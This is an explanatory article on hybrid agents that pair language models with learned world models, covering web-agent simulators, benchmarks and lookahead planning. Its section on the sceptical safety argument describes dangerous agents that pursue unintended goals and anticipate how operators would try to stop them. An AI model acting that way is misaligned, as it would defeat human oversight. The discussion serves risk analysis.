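# Hybrid agents pairing language models with learned world models

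## Language-model agents, world models and the question about risk

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. It receives a description of its environment, such as a web page, and outputs an action. Software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs its next action. People use such agents to browse websites, operate computers and write software.

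The simplest of these agents are reactive, meaning they pick each action from the current observation without simulating what would follow. Since about 2023, researchers have also built agents with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next given its current state and an action. In a hybrid agent, a language model proposes or chooses actions and a separate world model predicts their outcomes. Hybrid agents matter to the debate about AI risk because one argument that language models are safe is that they cannot foresee the consequences of their actions.

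### The task as a decision process

Papers on web agents usually describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The formalism is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Take an agent whose user wants a particular hard disk from an online shop. The process has these parts:

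- The state $s_t$ is everything that is true of the environment at step $t$. *WILBUR* (2024), a paper on a web agent of that name, includes the page's current structure, its network requests and the site's backend. In the shop, the state covers the real stock count and the delivery address on the server.
- The observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that reaches the agent. According to *Read More, Think More* (2026), this can be the page's HTML code, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). The agent may receive the words "in stock" and never the count.
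- The action $a_t$ is what the agent does: click a button, type "disk" into the search box, open an address.
- The transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. Clicking "place order" usually creates an order and charges a card. Occasionally another shopper has just bought the last disk, and the same click leads to an error page.
- The reward $r_t$ measures success. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, use a binary reward that indicates whether the agent completed the task.

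The loop repeats until the agent issues a stop action or reaches a step limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history adds nothing once the state is known. But the agent does not know the state, because two checkout pages can look identical even when the server has stored the right address for one and an old address for the other. The agent therefore has to work from its history $h_t$, which is everything it has seen and done up to step $t$ and may include an earlier page that showed the address.

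Another difficulty with web tasks is that some actions can't be undone. Gu and colleagues point out that a single shopping site has many of these, such as submitting an order or creating an account. An agent that clicks "place order" to learn what it does makes a real purchase. Predicting the result first could avoid unwanted purchases, provided the prediction is accurate enough.

### Policies, value functions and world models

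A policy is the rule or model that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ and the task $g$. In a language-model agent, the language model is the policy. Its prompt contains the task and history, and its output text is the action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$.

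A value function scores how promising a state or predicted outcome is for the goal. For the disk buyer, a page of search results for hard disks should score higher than a page of office chairs. A language model can also serve as the value function when prompted to judge how far along the task is.

A world model estimates $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next observation given the history and a candidate action. Developers train its parameters $\theta$ on recorded transitions, adjusting them to make the observations that actually followed more probable. Unlike the policy, the world model does not depend on the task $g$, because Zhu assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Engineers can therefore use one predictor for many tasks, but an accurate world model is equally useful for good and bad goals.

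Reinforcement learning has two broad forms, depending on whether the system learns such a predictor. Model-free methods estimate the policy or value function directly from experience. A model-free shopping agent learns to click "place order" after filling in the address because that sequence has earned reward before. Model-based methods learn how the environment behaves and use that knowledge to choose or improve actions. A model-based agent learns that the click produces a charge and a confirmation page, and can use that knowledge on a task it has never practised.

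*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a learned world model: planning with it during deployment, training a policy on experience it generates, and evaluating other systems. A policy trained inside a world model may never query it after training, but can keep the biases it picked up there. So inspecting a deployed agent's components won't always reveal whether a world model shaped its behaviour.

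### From Dyna to language models as predictors

The idea that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. An early landmark in reinforcement learning is Dyna, which Sutton (1991) described in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), after every real step a Dyna agent uses what just happened to update its estimates of how good actions are and its model of the environment. It then picks some situations and actions from its past, uses the model to predict what would follow, and learns from those simulated outcomes as if they were real. Sutton accepted that the model would often be wrong. A Dyna agent uses the simulation for learning and acts reactively, with no planning between perception and action.

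Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the idea to neural networks that work from images. Their agent had one network to compress each video frame into a short code, another to predict the next code from the current code and action, and a very small controller to choose actions. In one experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained the predictor on them, and then trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation. In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task.

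That success depended on how much randomness they put into the simulation. With very little, the controller survived for 2,086 steps in simulation, close to the maximum of 2,100. But it survived for only 193 steps in the real game, slightly worse than random play. The monsters in the simulation had stopped shooting. In other runs, the controller found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish. This is model exploitation, the tendency of a planner or learner to choose actions whose outcomes the world model wrongly predicts to be good.

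A world model need not produce a recognisable picture of the world. MuZero, presented by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), predicts only rewards, values and likely good moves, and it searches through sequences of these predictions. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi, without being given those rules itself. Dreamer is a family of agents that practise inside a learned model. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Its successor in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) obtained diamonds after being trained only on recorded experience.

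In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun published a position paper that gave a predictive world model a major role in autonomous machine intelligence. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) traces the use of language models as world models to work on reasoning in 2023, followed by web navigation and simulated training environments. Earlier systems had mostly learned the dynamics of one game or robot from its own data, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what happens when people click, buy, install and delete things. *DynaWeb* (2026) returns to Sutton's idea by having a language model predict the next web page and a web agent practise on the predictions.

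### Several things called world models

The term is now used well beyond this lineage. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds generative models of 3D scenes, sorts current usage by which part of the POMDP loop a system outputs. Renderers output observations, as pixels for people to look at. A video model that generates a flight over a city is a renderer, and its buildings may not keep their shape if the viewer tries to drive between them. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics accurate enough for a program to compute with. Planners output actions, as robot-control models do.

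Planners in this sense are called policies in reinforcement learning. The predictor in a hybrid agent is closest to a simulator, but the match is loose. The predictor in *DynaWeb* outputs an accessibility tree, which is an observation rather than the full state of the website. However, another program has to act on this output, so a page that looks plausible but has the wrong consequences is useless. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, accordingly judges world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible.

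Conditioning on actions makes such decisions possible. A model trained only on videos or browsing sessions can predict what tends to come next, but Zhu notes that it averages over the actions in its data, which limits its use for planning. To choose between two buttons, an agent needs a separate prediction of what happens after pressing each one.

World Labs also contrasts language models, which learn the statistics of text, with world models, which learn the statistics of space and time. This contrast is real for a robot in a kitchen but much weaker for a web agent, whose environment is largely text.

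World models can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit world model can be queried on its own, as a separate component or through a separate call. Given a situation and an action, it predicts what will happen before the action is taken. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge stored in the weights of a model that chooses actions, with no separate predictor to query. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, but *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and classifies learned networks as "implicit".

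Whether a world model is explicit or implicit depends on how the system uses its predictions, so the same weights can be either. Gu and colleagues prompt one language model, GPT-4o, to propose actions and then prompt it again to predict what each would do. Because the prediction comes from a separate call, the world model is explicit even though there is no second network. By contrast, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train a policy to predict the next observation as a side task during reinforcement learning. Once deployed, the policy only outputs actions, so whatever it learned about their consequences is implicit.

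### The sceptical argument

World models enter the debate about risk through a short argument for calm:

1. Dangerous goal pursuit requires a predictive world model.
2. Language models lack a predictive world model.
3. Therefore language models are not dangerous agents.

In this argument, an agent is dangerous if it competently and persistently pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend, and if they would find it hard to stop. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does harm, but is not necessarily dangerous in this sense. A system that keeps going when people get in its way has to anticipate, somehow, what they will do and which of its own actions would get around them, so a link between danger and prediction is plausible.

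It is hard to find one meaning of "world model" that makes both premises true. If it means an explicit model, a language model running alone lacks one by definition, but it's no longer clear that competent goal pursuit requires one. Lu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, completed 14.8% of the text-based household tasks in ALFWorld with prompting alone. After ordinary reinforcement learning, with no simulator, it completed 77.6%. These tasks are not dangerous, but the improvement shows how much competence an agent can gain without explicit prediction.

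If implicit knowledge counts as a world model, the link between danger and prediction is much easier to accept. Whether language models lack a world model then becomes an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) found that agents built on the best language models of the time, which are now old, were bad at predicting how their actions would change a web page. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) still describes the world models of current agents as implicit and fragmented, with pieces scattered over prompts, weights, tools and controller code, but this is a much weaker claim than saying they have none. Zhu cites evidence that a language model trained on records of Othello games formed an internal representation of the game's world, but warns that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or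 over long horizons. A theorem also shows that, under certain conditions, sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.

Even if, despite these doubts, language models have no world model at all, the safety argument covers only the language model, and people deploy whole systems. Adding an explicit world model gives the system the very thing whose absence was supposed to make it safe. This doesn't require a new architecture or even retraining the language model. Gu and colleagues ran a reactive agent and a hybrid agent on the same model, GPT-4o, and the difference lay in the extra calls that simulated and scored each candidate action. Anyone reassured by the missing world model should therefore be less reassured by such a system.

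This does not show that hybrid agents are dangerous. In the argument, a world model is necessary for danger but not sufficient, and a predictor does not by itself add an unintended goal. A sceptic can also argue that dangerous agency may require predicting how an operator will respond, over several days, to an agent that has stopped following instructions, which is much harder than predicting the page that follows a click. That position seems reasonable, but it no longer rests on the simple claim that language models have no world model. It depends instead on how accurate the attached predictor is, how far ahead it predicts and whether it can predict people's behaviour.

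Developers can make agents more capable in three ways, and each affects the argument differently. They can combine the language model with an explicit world model, which supplies what the language model lacks. They can replace the language model with another architecture, as LeCun's disputed research programme proposes, in which case what language models lack is irrelevant because the agent is no longer a language model. Or they can extend the language model through further reinforcement learning alone, with no separate predictor, so any world model has to form inside the policy.

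It is hard to tell from task scores how much of a world model a language-model agent has learned. Lu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model which actions earn reward but little about what those actions do. When they added next-observation prediction to the training, success on ALFWorld rose from 70.0% to 77.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 77.6% to 80.6% for one with 7 billion. The larger model may have gained less because it had already learned more about the consequences of its actions, or only because it had less room to improve.

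## Language models as simulators of environments

Web and terminal agents receive mostly text from their environments, so a developer can use a language model as a world model by giving it a situation and an action and asking what the environment would return. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes a prompt that does this for ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The prompt contains the task, the history, the current observation and the action just taken. The model reasons about the action's effect and then writes the observation it predicts.

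### Inputs, outputs and scoring

The prompt usually also includes a description of the environment, according to *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026). To simulate several steps, software adds each prediction to the history and prompts the model for the next one, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later prediction.

Many prompts also contain the user's goal, although an action's effects do not depend on it. The goal helps the predictor pick out the relevant parts of a page, but it could also bias the predictor towards outcomes in which the user succeeds, which would make it less reliable for checking plans.

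The simulator has to infer the hidden state from the history, which is difficult. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt, after which the terminal prints nothing. When the agent tries to read the file many turns later, the simulator should predict an error message. No earlier observation shows that the file is gone, so the simulator has to work that out from the delete command and keep track of it. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) adds that a realistic state may not fit into one prompt. A fixed prompt can then omit the fact that decides the outcome and include much that is irrelevant.

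The output can be a full observation, such as the whole accessibility tree of the next page. This gives the agent something to act on, but it is long, and most of it repeats the previous page. The output can also be a structured state, which is a list of objects and their properties. The predictor can list only the properties that change, and a program fills in the rest. The shortest option is a description in ordinary language, such as "the cart now holds one hard disk." Another language model can easily judge whether that is progress, but the description is less useful for simulating a long session because it doesn't include the buttons the agent could click next. Some simulators also predict a reward, usually whether the task is now complete.

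Scoring methods are just as varied. The strictest is exact match, which counts a correct paraphrase as an error. A looser method uses a second language model as judge. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the judge compares the prediction with the real output, requiring an exact match for details such as computed results but accepting any plausible value for details such as timestamps. Researchers can also test whether the predictions lead an agent to better decisions, without scoring the text itself.

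### The World-Model-Augmented web agent

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae and colleagues built one of the first web agents to use a trained language model as its simulator. Before building it, they ran two tests on four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For these tests, people carried out 100 instructions from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, to provide the correct actions and the resulting pages.

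The first test gave each model a page and a correct action, and the model had to pick the real next page over a similarly worded page from the same browsing session. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%, and humans did far better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to chance. The similarity between the pages made the test hard, but a simulator that can't tell such pages apart is not much use for choosing between actions.

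The second test gave each model ten candidate actions, one of them correct. Given only the current page, the models picked the correct action 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when the prompt also showed the page that each action would actually lead to, so it benefited from seeing outcomes that it could not predict itself. A learned predictor would have to be perfect to provide the same information. Even with that information, GPT-4o chose wrongly 27% of the time, so poor prediction was not its only problem.

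#### Training the predictor

Chae and colleagues then trained a world model in these steps:

1. **Collect transitions.** A language model wrote 870 user instructions for the WebArena sites, and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted each one several times. After removing repeated pairs of page and action, the researchers had about 14,000 examples. Each contained the instruction $I$, the page $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next page $o_{t+1}$.
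2. **Match page elements.** An accessibility tree in this data runs to about 4,000 tokens (word pieces) on average, and a click often changes only a few of them. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest pairing between two sets, to pair elements of the old page with elements of the new one. From the pairing, a program listed which elements the action had updated, deleted or added.
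3. **Describe only the differences.** A language model turned each list into a short description in plain language, $\tilde{o}_{t+1}$, which replaced the full next page as the thing to predict.
4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write the description when given the instruction, the page and the action. In standard notation, training lowers $-\sum \log p_\phi(\tilde{o}_{t+1} \mid I, o_t, a_t)$ over the examples, where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters.

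At each step of a task, the policy proposes several actions. The world model describes the result of each, a value function scores the descriptions, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score. The value function is another Llama-3.1-8B, trained to estimate how far along in a task an action comes. The policy needs no training, so the world model can be added to an existing agent.

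#### Results and cost

On WebArena's 812 tasks, choosing actions this way raised the success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o as the policy and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Humans complete about 78% of these tasks. Some other agents of the time also did much better. One with policies written by hand reached 35.8%, although it could take up to 30 actions per task, while the World-Model-Augmented agent could take only five. These scores are now of historical interest, and the improvement from adding the predictor is more informative than the totals.

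The benefit varied a lot between sites. With GPT-4o-mini, success on map tasks rose from 11.6% to 22.3%, and on GitLab, a site for managing code, from 3.1% to 8.7%. On the shopping site it rose only from 18.8% to 19.3%. General knowledge about websites doesn't include which products a particular shop stocks, and Chae and colleagues suggest that a shop has too many possible search results for the world model to learn.

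The researchers also tested their world model on Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded human browsing on 137 websites. Adding it to an existing agent, Agent Workflow Memory, raised the share of tasks with every step correct from 15.3% to 25.4% for new tasks on familiar websites, from 6.2% to 8.5% on unfamiliar websites, and from 9.5% to 10.1% in unfamiliar subject areas. The researchers describe this as strong generalisation, but the gain was much smaller on websites outside the training data.

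The main rival was a tree-search agent, which tries actions in the real environment and backtracks when the results are poor. It scored 19.2% on WebArena, compared with 16.6% for the World-Model-Augmented agent. However, it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140, because backtracking means starting again and repeating every earlier action. Backtracking also cannot undo a real purchase. The tree-search agent's model calls cost 6.8 times as much, partly because it processed images as well as text.

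The researchers also removed parts of the system and reran it on 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The full agent completed 22.0% of the tasks, and an agent that scored actions without any prediction completed 18.0%. With an untrained GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, the agent completed 17.5%, so prompting alone brought no benefit. With a predictor trained to write out the whole next page, it completed 14.5%, worse than with no predictor. The smaller gaps could be noise, since four percentage points is only eight tasks, but the full-page result supports the decision to have the predictor describe only the differences.

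An inspection of 50 faulty predictions from the trained model found that 42% included things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop did not sell. Another 26% got wrong how web elements work, for example by predicting that a search would succeed when the agent had typed a new keyword after the old one without deleting it. A further 24% were true but too vague to help.

### Fine-tuned simulators of text environments

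A year later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported much higher accuracy in *From Word to World*, using models of about the same size. They used five text environments. ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld and TextWorld (text adventures) are games with fixed rules. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of a wide range of software tools. They recorded 40,000 GPT-4o sessions for each game and 70,000 for WebShop, including failures. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the environment's next response. A prediction counted as correct only if both the text and the success signal matched exactly.

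| Environment | Best prompted model, with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | single-turn, so none |

The simulator's accuracy was near 100% in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting state. This description can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Fixed rules and complete starting information left little to guess. Accuracy was lower in TextWorld and WebShop, where the simulator had no such description. TextWorld can also describe the same state in several ways, so exact match understates the simulator's accuracy there.

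The last column of the table measures how well whole simulated sessions transfer to the real environment. An agent works inside the simulator, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. They then divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's normal success rate there. GPT-4o, for example, normally succeeded on 29.4% of WebShop tasks, but its actions from the simulated shop succeeded on 16.5% when replayed, a ratio of 0.56. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1. Most of the drop therefore came from made-up products, and much less came from errors in simulating how the shop works.

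The ratio compares only overall success rates, so it can be high even when the simulator is wrong about individual sessions. The simulator can also overestimate success. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game inside the Qwen simulator, but only 69% of those winning sequences worked in the real game.

Weaker agents tended to have lower ratios. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from GPT-4o sessions and so contained few of the odd actions that weaker agents take. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, they replaced some of these sessions with sessions from three other agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, even though none of the new sessions were its own. This matters when a simulator is used to check actions for safety, because the actions most worth checking may be ones that a normal agent rarely takes.

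The amount of data needed depended on the environment. Accuracy in the three games levelled off at about 20,000 sessions, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 sessions, and on StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples.

Even the imperfect WebShop simulator helped agents. A WebShop task ends at checkout, so an agent cannot undo a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two such checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, already the best agent, rose from 61% to 62%. Allowing more checks did not always help. With a limit of 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was only 25.6%.

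### Judging a simulator by its decisions

The checkout result suggests that a more accurate predictor is not always more useful. Suppose two actions are worth 80 and 100 points. If a predictor values them at 80 and 200, its error on the second action is 100 points, but the agent still chooses the better action. If it values them at 80 and 70, the error is only 30 points, but the agent chooses the worse one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, argue for this reason that average prediction accuracy is a poor test of a world model for an agent. They add that some states matter far more than others, and that an agent's success rate depends on its search method and value function as well as its world model. The World-Model-Augmented agent's WebArena scores therefore don't measure the quality of its world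 model alone.

Their alternative tests GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, on 31 text games with tasks from washing clothes to forging a key. The prompt states the rules of each game. The first test, policy verification, starts with a sequence of $N$ actions known to complete the task. The researchers run the first $(1-\rho)N$ actions in the real game, and the language model simulates the remaining $\rho N$. The model passes if it correctly predicts the final score, the end of the game and the win. When $\rho = 1$, it simulates the entire game.

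Accuracy fell as the simulated share grew. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini, especially on tasks that needed specialist knowledge. The number of steps predicted difficulty only weakly, since long tasks on familiar subjects could be easy and a few critical steps caused many of the failures.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this test included only correct sequences. A model that predicted a win for every plan would therefore get the win right every time. For an agent choosing between plans, the more dangerous mistake is approving a bad one, as the TextWorld simulator did for GPT-4o-mini, and policy verification does not measure how often that happens.

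In the second test, the model suggested actions for each step of a known solution. GPT-4o's ten suggestions, from about 800 possible actions at each step, included the reference action in most tasks. In the third test, the model both chose the actions and predicted their results, and the researchers then ran the finished plan in the real game. Success generally fell and results became erratic as the model planned a larger share of the steps. Some failures came from output in the wrong format. A language model can therefore propose, predict and plan without a separate policy, as the paper's title states, but combining these roles made the system less reliable in these experiments.

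### Inferring the rules of a hidden machine

Language models are trained on many descriptions of kitchens and online shops, which helps them predict how these environments behave. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by asking agents to work out the rules of an environment that nobody had described to them. The environment was a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. For example, a two-state machine can check whether a string contains an even number of a's.

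The agent could ask whether the hidden machine accepted a particular string, or propose a complete machine and ask whether it was correct. Performance dropped sharply on machines with more states. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than those that do not, but they still planned their questions badly, failed to combine the evidence and proposed machines that did not fit it. The demonstration for *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* runs L* and TTT, two classic algorithms for this problem, on the same machine for comparison. These algorithms were far more reliable than the language models and needed fewer questions.

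This is evidence about discovering new rules, and only weak evidence about predicting a familiar website. Many real environments fall between the two. A company's internal software may look ordinary but follow approval rules that exist nowhere else and change every few months. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* argues that an agent should look up such rules when it needs them, because a model trained on the old rules fails once the company changes them. An agent that is bad at discovering rules can still predict well if they are written down where it can read them.

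### Do language models already have world models?

Chae and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) disagree much more in their conclusions than in their findings. Chae and colleagues concluded that language models had no world model of the web, while Li and colleagues concluded that language models can be reliable world models.

One difference is training, since the accuracies near 100% come from models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of sessions from the environment they simulate. These results show that a small language model can learn to simulate a rule-governed environment almost perfectly, but not that it could do so before fine-tuning. Zhu also distinguishes between the general knowledge a model picks up from text and the better predictions it makes after training on recorded interactions. The World-Model-Augmented agent is consistent with this, since its predictor helped only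 after fine-tuning.

Output format can also make a model appear to know less than it does. Without examples, GPT-5 predicted 13.1% of ScienceWorld responses exactly, compared with 45.8% for the older GPT-4o. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5 rose to 49.4% in ScienceWorld and from 9.2% to 44.3% in TextWorld. Three examples can teach a model a few rules of a game, but it seems more likely that they mainly showed GPT-5 the wording of the games' replies. The web test avoids this problem by offering a two-way choice, so format cannot explain the 54.75% score there. The similarity of the two pages and the limits of 2024 models explain it better.

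Current models are much stronger in general, but simulation remains hard for them. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks drawn from code, business software, games, science and dialogue. In each task, the model sees the history of a session and a final action, and must predict the environment's response. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the actions. A program grades whatever can be checked mechanically, and a language model grades the rest. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.4%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

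Some of these totals need adjusting before they can be used to judge prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks, mostly because of safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and each refusal counted as a failure. It passed about 45% of the rest, though these may not be a typical sample. The marking is also all or nothing, so one wrong value in a long answer fails the task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.0% of GlobeBench, but scored 56.6 out of 100 on the benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which gives partial credit on different tasks. Neither score alone is enough to judge how good a world model it is.

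On average, the 20 models in GlobeBench were right 43.5% of the time when the final action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in the action, and 5.1% when it also changed things not named. Nearly all the tasks in this last group are long artificial audits that depend on events hundreds of turns back, so Saban and colleagues warn that the figures show which tasks are hard but do not prove why.

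In one of these audits, the model must decide whether to allow certain requests under a voting rule. The voting weights depend on a number that the session changes 49 times and never displays. GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated the number as 89 and allowed the first request. Grok 4.6 calculated 262, applied all the formulas correctly to that number, and denied the request. As in the smaller example of the deleted file, the error was in tracking the environment's state, not in applying its rules.

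Current language models can often predict the direct effect of an action in a familiar setting, and fine-tuning can make a small model very accurate in a narrow one, so the sceptic's general claim that language models lack a world model is too strong. Models are much less reliable at tracking hidden state over a long session, and some evidence suggests they are poor at discovering unfamiliar rules. These results don't show whether models can predict how people would respond to a misbehaving agent. The pass rate on GlobeBench's dialogue tasks was only 11.8%, but largely because so many of them involve indirect effects.

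Developers can also address language models' weakness with hidden state by adding components outside the model. Long and colleagues built Trace2Env, a simulator that needs no fine-tuning. It stores what past sessions reveal about an environment in a reference file and keeps a separate record of the current state. A language model consults both before predicting, and software checks each proposed change before adding it to the record. Trace2Env made better individual predictions than a model given everything in one prompt, and actions that an agent chose in the simulation more often remained valid in the real environment.

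Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent may also need to know what its world model leaves uncertain. For example, a driver planning to change lanes may imagine an empty lane and pull out instead of first checking the blind spot. For three text games, the researchers hand-built trackers that list where an object might be, and let the agent query them. This improved the agents' performance, even when they could already simulate their actions. The trackers relied on the researchers' knowledge of each game, and the paper leaves open the harder problem of learning to keep such a record from experience.

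## Choosing actions by simulated lookahead

A simulator can predict what a click would do, but something still has to decide whether to click. In lookahead, the agent predicts and scores the outcomes of several candidate actions before carrying one out. WebDreamer, the web agent that Gu and colleagues built on GPT-4o, repeats these steps:

1. The policy proposes up to $k$ actions for the current page $o_t$.
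2. A second prompt discards the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving a shorter list $A'_t$.
3. The world model predicts the outcome of each remaining action.
4. The value function scores each predicted outcome.
5. The browser carries out the action with the highest score.
6. The agent observes the real result and returns to step 1.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the rule

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t} \ \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o_t, a)).$$

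Here $\mathrm{sim}(o_t, a)$ is the predicted outcome of taking action $a$ on page $o_t$, $\mathrm{score}$ turns that prediction into a number, and $\arg\max$ picks the action with the largest number. The selected action always comes from the list, so even a perfect predictor doesn't help if the policy never proposes the right action.

The agent can also look further ahead. With a planning horizon of $H = 2$, the language model proposes an action for the predicted page, the world model predicts the result, and the value function scores the whole rollout. The agent carries out only the first action, then discards the rest of the rollout and plans again from the real page. Control engineers call this scheme model predictive control and were using it decades before language models. Each real observation replaces a prediction, so an error about a later step may not matter if the agent replans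 before reaching it.

Lookahead takes many more model calls than reacting, which takes one call per action. Suppose the agent runs $M$ rollouts of $H$ steps for each of $k$ candidate actions. Each rollout needs $H$ predictions, $H-1$ imagined actions and one score, which makes $2H$ calls. Adding one call to propose the candidates and one to filter them gives $2 + 2kMH$ calls per real action. With three candidates and one rollout each, that is 8 calls at $H = 1$ and 20 at $H = 3$.

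### A worked example

Gu and colleagues illustrate WebDreamer with an agent looking for a disk on a shopping site. The agent considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. WebDreamer scores each rollout 1.0 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong, then averages the scores over several rollouts. In their illustration, "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8. The other numbers below are invented to show how such a score could arise from five two-step rollouts per action.

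| Candidate action | Typical prediction | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Office Products" | Pens, paper and desk lamps | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Click "Electronics" | A storage category, then a list of hard disks | 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Type "Disk" | Hard disks mixed with music discs and brake discs | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 |

The agent clicks "Electronics". If the world model had predicted only phones and televisions on the Electronics page, with no storage category, the scores for that action might have fallen to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.4. Typing "Disk" would then have had the highest score, so the agent would have done that instead, even though the page, the goal and the candidates were the same.

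### Reasoning via Planning

WebDreamer simplifies an earlier, more thorough kind of search. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) argued that language models plan badly because they lack an internal world model. Their method, Reasoning via Planning, prompts a language model to propose next actions and separately prompts the same model to predict the state an action would lead to. The second prompt adds no knowledge to the model's weights, so the model must already have had much of the predictive knowledge they said it lacked.

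One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The state is a description of where each block is, and an action moves one block. The system explores possible plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a predicted state and each branch is an action. The search also keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It repeats four phases:

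1. **Selection.** Starting from the current state, the search follows promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** The language model suggests several actions from there and predicts the state that each would produce. These states become new nodes.
3. **Simulation.** The search continues from a new node to the end of a plan, each time taking the action with the best immediate reward.
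4. **Back-propagation.** The search uses the rewards along this path to update $Q$ for every action on it.

In the selection phase, the search has to balance branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. It picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}},$$

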